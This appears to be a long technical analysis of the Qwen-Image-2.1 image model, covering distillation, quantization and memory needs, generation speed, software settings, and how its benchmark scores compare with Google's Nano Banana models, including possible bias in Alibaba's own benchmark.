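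|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.9596 | 0.9621 |
| Counting | 0.7781 | 0.7906 |
| Colours | 0.9282 | 0.9202 |
| Position | 0.8550 | 0.7975 |
| Giving each object the right property | 0.7925 | 0.7300 |
| Overall | 0.8856 | 0.8667 |

The overall score fell by 0.02, but the scores for position and for matching properties to objects each fell by about 0.06. The faster model included the right objects about as often, but was more likely to put them in the wrong place or swap their colours. If Qwen's Turbo has the same weakness, users would notice it most in crowded scenes and in edits with several references.

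Distillation can preserve a model's ability to render text. *Phased DMD* distilled the first Qwen-Image by dividing distribution matching into stages that cover different noise levels, and the resulting model still rendered text accurately on prompts from Qwen's website. In a test on another model, Wan2.1, plain four-step distribution matching lost fine detail. A variant called DMD2 restored quality but reduced variety.

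### Loss of variety

Few-step models often produce very similar pictures from different random starts. *TWIST* (2026) calls this a severe collapse in diversity and trains a small extra network that changes the starting noise to counteract it. A user who generates four drafts of a poster to choose from benefits less from a faster model if the drafts are nearly identical. Variety matters less in most edits, where the supplied picture determines much of the result.

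Tianhe Wu, a core contributor to version 2.0, is also the first author of a paper on this problem, *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the paper, plain distribution matching produced good pictures but reduced their variety. The proposed remedy changes where each loss is used in training. It increased variety with almost no extra computation, and quality remained competitive. Whether Qwen used it for Turbo is unknown.

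*CrossDistill* (2026) combines path-based training with distribution matching instead. In tests on the video model Wan2.1, its four-step student produced more varied results than one trained with distribution matching alone and had a higher total score than the strongest competing four-step model.

Most of the loss of variety may occur in the first step. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) compared a teacher with its four-step student and found that the student's response to different starting noise was weakened most in that step. When the teacher handled that part of the process and the student took the other three steps, most of the variety returned. Training a small adapter for the student's first step raised a standard measure of variety by 48.3%. The tests covered three image models and one video model, but not Qwen-Image-2.1.

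A developer could try the same exchange with Qwen's two models, since Turbo probably uses the same latent as the base model. The base model would run until the noise falls to the level where Turbo's second step starts, and Turbo would then run its remaining seven steps. If the base model took five steps, a picture would need 12 passes instead of 8. With references, each model would have to compute its own cache because their weights differ. For ten references, each with a quarter of the new picture's pixels, the work would rise from 10.5N with Turbo alone to 17N, compared with 42.5N for the base model alone.

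## Running the model on one's own hardware

Turbo is faster than the base model but needs just as much memory, because its generator has the same 7 billion parameters. Qwen's sample code for Turbo loads the weights in bfloat16 (BF16), which uses two bytes per parameter. The generator therefore takes 14 GB and the 8-billion-parameter encoder takes 16 GB. The VAE adds about 0.7 GB if it is the same size as in version 2.0. The total is nearly 31 GB, too much for a 24 GB graphics card if all three networks have to be on it at once.

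The first Qwen-Image needs almost twice as much. Qwen's complete download for that model is 57.7 GB, including 40.9 GB for the generator, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image gets native support in ComfyUI* (2025).

The program also needs working memory for intermediate results, and the amount grows with the size of the picture. For example, if a layer near the end of the VAE produces 100 two-byte values per pixel, its output takes 0.2 GB for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture and 0.8 GB for a 2,048 by 2,048 one. Using fewer denoising steps saves little memory, because each step can reuse the previous step's memory. Reference images need additional memory for the key-value cache.

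### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Quantization saves memory by rounding the parameters to values that fit into fewer bits. With 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), a program takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value M, and stores each weight w as a whole number q from −127 to 127:

q = round(127 w / M)

To use the weight, the program calculates qM / 127. The possible values are evenly spaced, so the rounding error is about the same for small and large weights. The 8-bit floating-point format FP8 spaces them closely near zero and further apart for larger numbers. The table shows what happens to two weights in a group where M is 0.5, using FP8 without a scale and, for comparison, 4-bit whole numbers from −7 to 7:

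| Original weight | INT8 | FP8 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.299 | 0.313 | 0.286 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0 |

At 4 bits, a small weight that shares a scale with much larger ones can be rounded to zero. Practical 4-bit formats reduce this error by dividing the weights into small groups, each with its own scale. Developers can also keep the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. Unsloth measured how sensitive each part of Qwen-Image-2.1's generator is and chose each part's precision accordingly.

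These measures take up space, so a "4-bit" file uses more than 4 bits per parameter. Unsloth's *Run Qwen-Image-2512 in stable-diffusion.cpp Tutorial* lists a 4-bit file of 13.1 GB for the older 20-billion-parameter generator, or about 5.1 bits per parameter. At the same rate, 2.1's generator would take 4.5 GB and its encoder 5.1 GB, for a total of 9.6 GB. This is consistent with Unsloth's figure of 11 GB of graphics memory for running 2.1 from 4-bit files, which leaves about 1.4 GB for the VAE and working memory.

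The older generator needs much stronger compression to reach a similar size. ByteShape's *Qwen-Image-2512 GGUF (ShapeLearn Quantized)* offers it in six sizes, from 16.87 GB down to 7.77 GB. The smallest uses about 3 bits per parameter and is still larger than the 8-bit version of 2.1's generator.

Unsloth describes its memory figures as estimates, "not tested minimums", and suggests these starting points:

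| Hardware | Format | Picture size |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card with 12–16 GB | 4-bit | 1024 × 1024 |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | INT8 or FP8 | 512 × 512 |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 4-bit | 1024 × 1024 |
| No graphics card, 12–16 GB of ordinary memory | 4-bit, including the encoder | Not given |
| Apple computer with at least 12–16 GB of shared memory | Compressed GGUF file | Not given |

The encoder may explain why the starting size on a 24 GB card is only 512 by 512 pixels, even though the 8-bit generator takes about 7 GB. If the program leaves the encoder in BF16, the two networks together take 23 GB, leaving almost no memory for the image. In that case, compressing the encoder or moving it off the card would free far more memory than compressing the generator further.

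### How much quantization changes the picture

Unsloth compared the two 8-bit formats using LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. A program puts both pictures through a network trained to recognize images and compares the network's internal results:

LPIPS = Σ_l average of |w_l ⊗ (f_l − g_l)|²

Here f_l and g_l are the normalized outputs of layer l for the two pictures, w_l contains learned weights, and the average is over all positions. Identical pictures score 0. LPIPS is more tolerant of small changes, such as a slightly shifted blade of grass, than a direct pixel comparison, which would penalize them heavily.

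Unsloth also gives the structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and patterns. There, 1 means identical.

| Measure | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 7.26 GB | 7.12 GB |
| Mean LPIPS | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| Highest LPIPS | 0.167 | 0.329 |
| Mean SSIM | 0.936 | 0.899 |

The INT8 file is 2% larger than the FP8 file, but its mean LPIPS is 43% lower, and Unsloth uses INT8 by default. The spacing of the values each format can represent may explain much of the difference in LPIPS. If weights follow a bell curve and the largest in a group is four standard deviations from zero, the typical rounding error is about 0.9% of a standard deviation with INT8 and 2.7% with FP8. FP8 is more accurate for the smallest weights, but its errors on larger weights outweigh this.

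These scores measure how much a picture changed, and a changed picture isn't necessarily worse. Denoising can amplify a tiny error. In the earlier example with the values +1 and −1, starting just above zero leads to +1 and starting just below it leads to −1, and both are valid pictures. A high LPIPS may therefore mean only that a cat is facing the other way. For lettering, counting wrong characters separately would be more useful.

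Unsloth's comparison leaves out the 4-bit files it recommends to most people with smaller graphics cards, so their loss of quality is unmeasured. Unsloth also doesn't say how many test pictures it used.

### Moving idle parts to ordinary memory

The encoder, the generator and the VAE run one after another, so they don't all have to be in graphics memory at once. With offloading, a program keeps idle parts in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them to the card when needed. The largest of the three in BF16 is the encoder, at 16 GB, which leaves about 8 GB for other data on a 24 GB card. Offloading doesn't round the weights, so it needn't change the picture.

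Moving whole networks costs little time because each has to move only about once per picture. On smaller cards, the program has to split the generator too. Unsloth says its FP8 version runs on 6 GB of graphics memory with offloading, but the file alone is 7.12 GB, so some of the generator's layers have to move to the card again at every step. The extra time is roughly:

steps × amount moved per step / transfer speed

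If 4 GB of the card's memory is available for weights, the computer has to move 3.1 GB to the card at each step. At 20 GB per second, this adds about 6 seconds over 40 steps, or a little over a second over Turbo's 8 steps. A slower connection adds more. Some programs shorten the delay by moving the next layer while the current one is running.

The 6 GB option therefore needs a computer with plenty of ordinary memory. Unsloth's tutorial for the older model includes the option `--offload-to-cpu`, which users with enough graphics memory can leave out. The tutorial also advises having more ordinary and graphics memory combined than the size of the generator's file. This is a minimum, since the encoder, the VAE and the operating system also need memory.

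Offloading can greatly reduce the graphics memory a model needs. DiffSynth-Studio, a program for running and training image models, loads parameters according to how much graphics memory is free. Its documentation gives a minimum of 8 GB for Qwen-Image, whose generator alone takes up 40 GB in BF16.

### Speed on particular graphics cards

The only published time for Qwen-Image-2.1 on a named card appears to be Martindale's figure of under 30 seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090. The picture size, number of steps and precision are unclear, but a rough calculation narrows down the possibilities. Each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token. If a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has 4,096 tokens, 40 steps take:

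2 × 7 billion × 4,096 × 40 ≈ 2,300 trillion operations

The RTX 3090 can do at most about 71 trillion operations per second in BF16, so the generator would need at least 32 seconds for a 2K picture, even without counting attention. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has a quarter as many tokens, which lowers the minimum to 8 seconds. Real programs don't reach the maximum speed, but the figure of under 30 seconds is still plausible for the smaller size. A 2K picture in that time would probably require fewer steps or faster 8-bit arithmetic.

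There are more measurements for the first Qwen-Image:

| Card | Format | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D, 24 GB | FP8 | 94 seconds for the first picture, 71 for the second |
| RTX 4090D, 24 GB | BF16 | 295 seconds for the first picture, 131 for the second |
| RTX 4060 Ti, 16 GB | FP8 | About 8 seconds per step |

The times for the RTX 4090D come from ComfyUI Wiki, which doesn't give the picture size or number of steps. The first picture probably took longer because its time included loading the model. In BF16, the generator is too large for the card, so at least 17 GB had to stay outside the card's memory. This probably accounts for much of the difference between 131 and 71 seconds, although the card also calculates faster in FP8. The BF16 version of 2.1's generator would fit on the same card.

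The third measurement is a rough figure that diffusiondoodles gives in *Qwen Image Model* for a computer with 64 GB of ordinary memory. At that speed, the 50 steps in Qwen's sample code would take almost seven minutes. The same computer needed 3.7 seconds per step for FLUX.1-dev.

A smaller model file doesn't always make image generation faster. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics cards, explains that cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the RTX 3090, can't calculate directly in FP8. The program first converts the weights back to BF16, so FP8 saves memory but not calculation time. The later Ada generation, which includes the RTX 4090D, can use FP8 directly.

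Speed also depends on the software. ByteShape offers a version of the older model with code optimized for the graphics card, and says this version runs each step two to three times as fast.

Without a graphics card, generation is slow. A processor that performs 1 trillion operations per second would need almost ten minutes to generate a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture at 40 steps, or about two minutes with Turbo. For occasional use, renting a graphics card may be more practical. Thunder Compute lists an A100 with 80 GB, enough for the whole model in BF16, at $1.09 an hour. At 30 seconds per picture, each would cost less than one cent, not counting setup time.

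### Why the same weights give different pictures

Unsloth recommends different settings for Diffusers and stable-diffusion.cpp, an open-source program written in C and C++:

| Setting | Diffusers | stable-diffusion.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 40 | 20 |
| Guidance scale | 1, which switches guidance off | 6 |
| Method for each step | The model's own default | Euler |
| Noise schedule | The model's own default | Automatic |

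Both columns require 40 passes through the generator, because guidance doubles the passes per step. Generation time may therefore be similar, but the stronger guidance and larger steps in stable-diffusion.cpp will change the pictures.

The Diffusers settings are better supported because they come from Qwen's own defaults. The 20 steps are the default in stable-diffusion.cpp and the number Unsloth used in a test, while the guidance scale comes from an example by the developers of stable-diffusion.cpp. Unsloth does not compare the two columns, so a user of stable-diffusion.cpp could reasonably also try 40 steps without guidance.

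If a user mixes the columns, forty steps with guidance take 80 passes, twice as many as either recommendation, while twenty steps without guidance take only 20 but may leave the picture softer. Users can't tell from the file format which column applies, because more than one program can run the same compressed file. Unsloth advises choosing the settings for the program that runs the model.

The noise schedule can change the result even when the number of steps is the same. Many programs have a setting called flow shift, which moves each noise level t to a new value:

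t' = kt / (1 + (k − 1)t)

With k = 3, the halfway point moves from 0.5 to 0.75, so the program spends more of its steps on the rough layout and fewer on fine detail. Unsloth recommends leaving this setting alone in both programs.

Using the same random seed in two programs doesn't guarantee the same picture. The programs can turn that seed into different starting noise, which can change the composition. Someone comparing INT8 with FP8, for example, should run both in the same program and change nothing else.

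### Features in different programs

Qwen-Image-2.1 runs in Diffusers. Unsloth's compressed files also work in Unsloth's own desktop program, in stable-diffusion.cpp and in ComfyUI, where users build image workflows from connected blocks. *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, by abenzerps, provides Turbo files in several formats, including MLX for Apple computers and NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. Hugging Face lists Draw Things and DiffusionBee as programs that can import Turbo.

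A program that can load the model may not support all of the model's features. Editing requires more code than generating from text, because the program must pass the user's pictures to both the encoder and the VAE. At launch, Unsloth's desktop program could use 2.1 only to generate pictures from text. It hides functions that the chosen model doesn't support, so a user can see what is missing before trying an edit.

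Add-ons must be compatible with the model as well as the program. A LoRA for the first Qwen-Image won't work with 2.1, because the LoRA's extra weights have to match the shape of the generator's layers. Unsloth warns in its tutorial for the older model that stable-diffusion.cpp and ComfyUI may need the VAE and generator files in a different format from Diffusers.

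## Alibaba's benchmark and the comparison with Nano Banana 2.0

Alibaba based its claim to have beaten Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on an internal benchmark, most likely Qwen-Image-Bench, which the company published in May 2026, four months before it released Qwen-Image-2.1.

2.1's margin of victory is unclear. The May results don't include 2.1, but they show the score it had to beat and give some idea of how meaningful a narrow lead on this test is.

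### The Google model in the comparison

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis lists Nano Banana 2 as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Nano Banana Pro as Gemini 3 Pro Image. Google uses "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models, so Alibaba did not choose the model Google sells as its top product for the comparison.

Whether Pro is stronger than Nano Banana 2.0 depends on the test. On Alibaba's benchmark, Nano Banana 2.0 beats Pro by 0.37 points with Chinese prompts and 0.26 with English ones. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests image models at the limits of their abilities, Pro scores 40.0 points and Nano Banana 2.0 scores 25.4. A model that beats Nano Banana 2.0 therefore hasn't necessarily beaten the best model Google had.

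### Prompts, criteria and judge

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, describe a test of 1,000 prompts from 17 fields of application. Each prompt exists in Chinese and English, and half are short and half long. The benchmark has 56 criteria, grouped into 23 abilities and then into five pillars:

- Quality covers sharpness, noise, surface textures and physical plausibility.
- Aesthetics covers composition, colour, lighting, anatomy and style.
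- Alignment is agreement with the prompt, for example in the number, colour and position of objects.
- Real-world fidelity covers animals, objects, historical periods and cultures, along with social bias and safety.
- Creative generation covers lettering, design work, visual storytelling and imagination.

For each prompt, the team first picked at least three criteria to test. The language models Qwen3-Max, from Alibaba, and ChatGPT-5.2, from OpenAI, then drafted the text. Professional artists threw out trivial or ambiguous drafts and rewrote weak ones. A language model expanded some of the remaining prompts into long versions.

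A model called Q-Judger scores each picture, using the prompt, the picture and a checklist. Alibaba made it by further training Qwen3.6-27B, one of its own vision-language models, on more than 130,000 pictures scored by people. The 80 annotators had art-school degrees in photography, directing or fine arts, and at least three of them scored each picture without knowing which model had made it.

Alibaba has released the prompts and the judge. Stability AI's copy of the evaluation software, *Qwen-Image-Bench*, can recompute the leaderboard from stored responses in the released data. It is unclear whether the pictures are public.

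### One prompt through the scoring

For each criterion, Q-Judger gives 0 for a clear defect, 1 for no defect or 2 for concrete excellence, or marks it as not applicable. The program converts these to points:

0 → 0, 1 → 60, 2 → 100

The step from 0 to 1 is larger because the team thought the difference between unacceptable and acceptable matters more to users than the difference between acceptable and excellent. A model rated acceptable on everything scores 60.

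One of the sample prompts in Tongyi Lab's *Beyond Basic Generation*, a summary by the Alibaba lab behind the benchmark, asks for a screenshot of a role-playing game in pixel style. It should show a town with a fountain, a weapon shop, an inn and three characters, and the upper left corner should read "HP 100/100" and "Gold 250". The prompt tests seven criteria. Suppose a model draws a charming town but writes "Gold 2S0":

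| Criterion | Ability | Pillar | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game design | Design applications | Creative generation | 60 |
| Art design | Design applications | Creative generation | 100 |
| Text accuracy | Text rendering | Creative generation | 0 |
| Position on the picture plane | Layout | Alignment | 100 |
| Elements form a coherent whole | Relations | Alignment | 60 |
| Resolution | Resolution | Quality | 60 |
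| Style control | Style control | Aesthetics | 100 |

The program averages within each ability, then within each pillar, then across the pillars that the prompt tests. Design applications gets 80 and text rendering 0, so creative generation gets 40. Alignment gets 80, quality 60 and aesthetics 100. The picture's total is:

(40 + 80 + 60 + 100) / 4 = 70

If the number in the corner were correct, text accuracy would score 60 and the total would be 77.5. The one wrong character therefore lowers the total by 7.5 points. A model's final score is the average over all 1,000 pictures, so a two-point lead equals avoiding one error of this size in roughly every four pictures.

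The averaging also gives some criteria much more weight than others. Resolution is the only quality criterion in this example, so it makes up a quarter of the total, twice as much as text accuracy. But all the models score between 60 and 63 on resolution, so it hardly separates them. Fairness and safety also do little to separate the models on real-world fidelity, because nearly every model scores about 60 on both. With Chinese prompts, Nano Banana 2.0 leads Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro by 5.2 points on world knowledge, the pillar's third ability, but by only 2.5 on the pillar as a whole. Models that are a point or two apart overall can therefore differ by more in particular abilities.

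### The published scores

Li and colleagues tested 18 models. To check the judge, they also collected ratings from 1 to 10 from human experts, which are in the last column.

| Model | Developer | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 64.69 | 65.23 | 9.10 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | Google | 59.82 | 59.59 | 8.71 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 59.65 | 60.42 | 7.43 |
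| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 59.45 | 59.33 | 8.63 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | Alibaba | 57.84 | 57.90 | 6.99 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 57.22 | 57.80 | 6.44 |
| Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | 56.78 | 56.95 | 5.50 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 56.21 | 56.48 | 4.80 |
| FLUX 2 Max | Black Forest Labs | 55.33 | 56.14 | 4.49 |
| FLUX 2 Pro | Black Forest Labs | 54.57 | 55.61 | 4.33 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 54.07 | 54.24 | 5.25 |
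| Qwen-Image-2512 | Alibaba | 52.06 | 51.32 | 5.45 |
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | Google | 51.99 | 52.42 | 4.72 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | 50.81 | 51.35 | 3.37 |
| Imagen 4.0 | Google | 50.29 | 51.08 | 4.61 |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 49.23 | 48.48 | 2.70 |
| Kling Image 2.1 | Kling AI | 48.26 | 48.89 | 3.13 |
| GLM-Image | Z.ai | 48.19 | 47.86 | 2.40 |

Qwen-Image-2.1 needed about 60 points to beat Nano Banana 2.0, roughly two more than Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro scored. With that score, it could still be almost five points behind GPT-Image-2. It may also be behind Alibaba's own Qwen-Image-3.0, which *WeLM-Image* (2026), a paper by the developers of another image model, lists at 61.69 points. The headline of Martindale's article calls 2.1 competitive with image models from OpenAI and Meta. The May test included no Meta model, so Alibaba must have added models later or also used other tests.

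A score near 60 would be more remarkable among models with downloadable weights. In May, the best of these were Qwen-Image-2512 with Chinese prompts and HunyuanImage 3.0 with English ones, both scoring around 52. Other developers have since reported higher scores for their own models. *WeLM-Image* claims the highest open-source score on the benchmark for the eight-step version of its model, but it is unclear how that version compares with 2.1.

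Broken down by pillar, the gap that 2.1 had to close looks like this:

| Pillar | Nano Banana 2.0's lead over Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro, Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.38 | −0.30 |
| Aesthetics | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Alignment | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| Real-world fidelity | 2.45 | 1.60 |
| Creative generation | 2.11 | 0.90 |

Before 2.1, Alibaba's model already beat the average of Nano Banana 2.0, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 on Chinese prompts by 11.4 points for text accuracy and 10.2 for storyboards. It was weaker at anatomy, game design and the appearance of real objects. Without 2.1's scores by pillar, it is impossible to tell whether it caught up in those areas or extended its lead in text accuracy. A larger lead in text accuracy would be just as useful to someone who makes posters, but would do little for someone who makes portraits.

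No model does well on anatomy. Nano Banana 2.0 averages 10 points with Chinese prompts, and since a pass is worth 60, at least five out of six applicable pictures must have failed. But the criterion also requires realistic skin with pores and fine lines, so many pictures may have failed because of smooth faces rather than malformed hands.

### How much a narrow lead means

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a rough estimate is possible. If the scores of single pictures have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, the average over 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of:

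1.96 × 15 / √1000 ≈ 0.9

The margin for the difference between two models is about 1.3 points if their scores vary independently, and smaller if both tend to score low on the same prompts. The differences of 0.2 to 0.4 points between Nano Banana 2.0, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro with Chinese prompts could therefore easily be due to chance, while a two-point lead probably would not be. *LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for combining reference images, does publish intervals, and reports a score of 78.4 for Nano Banana 2, plus or minus about 1.7.

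These margins cover only the choice of prompts, but settings and software can matter as much. *WeLM-Image* gives the first Qwen-Image 46.33 points, 2.2 below Alibaba's figure for English prompts and 2.9 below its figure for Chinese ones. The two teams may have used different numbers of denoising steps or a different mix of languages. The difference between their scores is larger than the gap between Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro and Nano Banana 2.0. Alibaba's comparison is reliable only if the company ran both models under the same conditions, and it is unclear whether it tested Google's model again in September or reused the score from May.

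Prompt rewriting can have an even larger effect. In *GenOlympiad*, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of GPT-Image-2.5 from 29.6 to 48.9, while a specialized prompt enhancer had almost no effect. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), having agents direct the generator raised its score on English prompts from 46.36 to 51.33 with agents built on Nemotron language models, and to 52.46 with GPT-6 agents. Version 2.0's prompt enhancer should help most with the 500 short prompts, but Li and colleagues don't mention whether it was switched on, or whether the commercial services rewrote prompts. If Alibaba used an enhancer for 2.1, people who run only the downloaded encoder, generator and VAE should expect a lower score.

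The experts' ratings are a further reason for caution. With English prompts, Q-Judger puts GPT-Image-1.5 ahead of Nano Banana 2.0 by 0.83 points, but the experts gave GPT-Image-1.5 7.43 out of 10 and Nano Banana 2.0 8.71. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0. Experts could also prefer the pictures from Google's model to those from Qwen-Image-2.1, even if Qwen-Image-2.1 scores higher on the benchmark.

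The benchmark also leaves out much of what 2.1 is designed to do. Every task starts from text alone, and Li and colleagues list interactive editing as future work. A higher score on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model handles reference images, marked regions or transparent backgrounds better. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), an outside test of editing, includes both 2.1 and Nano Banana 2.

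### Whether the benchmark favours Alibaba

About 30 of the benchmark's 38 authors also co-wrote the technical report on Qwen-Image-2.0. A team that builds both a model and its test can unintentionally bias the result, because it tends to choose prompts for the things it has been working on. For the Qwen team, these include long text, Chinese culture and page layouts, where its image models have been strong from the start.

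Q-Judger may also miss flaws that Qwen-Image-2.1 tends to produce. The judge and 2.1's encoder both come from the Qwen family, and Qwen models wrote many of the captions for the earlier image generators. If these models tend to miss a certain flaw, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, their captions won't mention it or help the generator avoid it. A judge that misses the same flaw won't deduct points for it, so Google's model would gain nothing from avoiding it.

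Training is a third possible source of bias. Alibaba presents the benchmark as "a trustworthy optimization signal" for developing image models, and Qwen already used scores from other models for reinforcement learning in version 2.0. It is unknown whether Qwen used Q-Judger in the same way for 2.1. If it did, the generator may have learned to produce what Q-Judger scores highly, including qualities that people don't care about. The May paper also lists the criteria on which a model like Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro would have to improve to reach the next tier. Working on these is a sensible way to make a better model, but it also makes the benchmark a less independent test of the result.

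Alibaba does not appear to have responded to these objections in connection with 2.1. Li and colleagues did address a related problem. They argue that benchmarks pass on the biases of a general-purpose model such as Gemini 2.5 when they use it both to judge pictures and to supply the labels for training other judges. They instead trained Q-Judger on human scores, which should remove some of the blind spots it would otherwise share with the generator.

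Alibaba's best model came fifth in the May results, which is evidence against crude favouritism. Alibaba had also fixed and published the prompts and the judge before it released 2.1, so it could not pick prompts afterwards to suit the new model.

The judge also agrees fairly well with people. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

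Here d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With Chinese prompts, the squared differences for the 18 models add up to 74, so ρ is 0.92. With English prompts, ρ is 0.90. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, and the judge can still put two close models in the wrong order, as it does with GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2.0.

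The same two rankings can reveal whether Q-Judger is kinder to Alibaba's models than the experts were:

| Model | Judge's rank, Chinese prompts | Judge's rank, English prompts | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen-Image | 16 | 17 | 17 |

There is no sign of it. The judge ranks one of the three models well below where the experts put it and the other two in about the same place. But Alibaba also organized the experts' ratings, and although it says the labels used to train the judge were blind, it doesn't say whether the final ratings were. Three models is also a very small sample, and all three predate the published version of Q-Judger, so the comparison can't detect a model that was trained to score well with it.

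*VIF-Bench* has more independent evidence on judges from the Qwen family. Its main scores come from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, but it also repeats the evaluation with Qwen3-VL-32B and reaches the same main conclusions. The Qwen judge scored Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 at 5.61 and its predecessor at 4.19, compared with 8.02 for Nano Banana Pro and 8.93 for GPT-Image-1.5. A Qwen judge can therefore rate Qwen's image models poorly. However, a small bias toward Qwen would not close gaps this wide, but could decide the comparison between 2.1 and Nano Banana 2.0.

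Developers outside Alibaba also use the benchmark, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports scores on it in both languages. Its English scores for Alibaba's models match the May paper to two decimal places, so they are probably copied and don't confirm Alibaba's measurements. The prompts are public and 2.1's weights are downloadable, so anyone with access to Nano Banana 2.0 could generate both sets of pictures and have a group of people, Q-Judger and another company's judge model score them without seeing the models' names.

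## What outside tests found

Google's Nano Banana 2 beat Qwen-Image-2.1 in the two outside tests that cover both models. In a benchmark of edits that need reasoning, Qwen-Image-2.1 solved 16% of the tasks and Nano Banana 2 solved 51%. Qwen-Image-2.1 did much better in public votes on pictures generated from text, where it ranked 18th overall and first among open-weight models.

### Edits that need reasoning

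Most editing instructions describe the result, such as a blue wall or a street without the car, but others require the model to work it out. One task in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* starts with a picture of a clock and gives three instructions in a row: move the time forward by an hour, turn the whole clock by 180 degrees, then turn the minute hand clockwise by 3,600 degrees. The last turn is ten full circles, so the minute hand should end up where it started. The model also has to keep the clock upside down and leave everything else unchanged.

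Shanghai Jiao Tong University and five other institutions published the benchmark, RISEBench++, on 9 October 2026. It has 1,000 tasks, each in English and Chinese. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores whether the edit is correct and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores how plausible the changed part looks. A task counts as solved only if the result gets full marks on all three.

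The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was the best closed model and HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct the best open-weight one.

| Tasks (number) | Qwen-Image-2.1 | Qwen-Image-2.0 | HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time (200) | 21.5 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Cause and effect (200) | 25.5 | 47.0 | 37.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
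| Space (200) | 24.5 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 45.0 | 64.0 |
| Logic (200) | 2.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 28.5 | 27.0 |
| Counterfactuals (100) | 16.0 | 36.0 | 21.0 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| Several edits in a row (100) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| All, English | 16.3 | 30.3 | 23.0 | 50.8 | 56.6 |
| All, Chinese | 17.0 | 29.4 | 22.7 | 51.0 | 55.5 |

With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error for 2.1's English total is about ±2.3 points. The older Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 17.1%, which is within that margin, while HunyuanImage scored clearly higher than both.

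Version 2.1 did best when everyday knowledge was enough. It solved 42.5% of the tasks about things melting, breaking or bending, but only 15% of the cause-and-effect tasks that needed physics, chemistry or another specialist subject. It scored zero on tasks that required several edits in a row, which is unsurprising because a model that gets each step right a quarter of the time, with independent errors, will complete a four-step task about once in 250 attempts.

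Version 2.1 did relatively well on tasks with more than one input picture. It solved 25 of the 78, as many as Qwen-Image-2.0 and ten more than Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. With Chinese instructions it solved 24 and the older model 12. These tasks involve, for example, producing the next frame of a sequence or piecing together a scene from several views, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model can combine ten pieces of furniture in a room.

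To check the automatic judges, the researchers had four people score 200 edits by two other models. The rank correlation between the judges' scores and the people's was 0.84 for correctness, 0.61 for preserving the rest of the picture and 0.41 for plausibility. The judges are therefore most reliable on correctness, where the models differ most. The judges could be biased towards Google's own models, but an OpenAI model came first, and a slight bias would not explain the 34-point gap between Nano Banana 2 and Qwen-Image-2.1.

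### Why version 2.0 scored higher

Qwen-Image-2.1 solved barely half as many tasks as its predecessor, Qwen-Image-2.0, even though their generators are the same size. One possible reason is that the researchers ran all closed models, including 2.0, through the companies' own paid services, which can rewrite a prompt before the generator receives it. Qwen built a prompt enhancer for 2.0, but none is known for the downloadable 2.1.

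Another experiment in the paper shows how much this can matter. The researchers took FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, a small open-weight model, and added helpers one at a time:

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B alone | 12.9% |
| With GPT-5.1 to work out the result and describe it | 40.5% |
| With tools for calculation and exact drawing as well | 42.6% |
| With a model that checks the result and asks for corrections | 48.0% |

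Most of the improvement came from the first helper, which told the image model what to draw. On tasks involving changes over time, the score rose from 16% to 58%. The small model could evidently draw many of the correct results but could not work them out from the original instruction. Users of 2.1 can try the same approach by asking a language model to describe the finished picture and adding the description to the prompt, though how much this would help 2.1 is untested.

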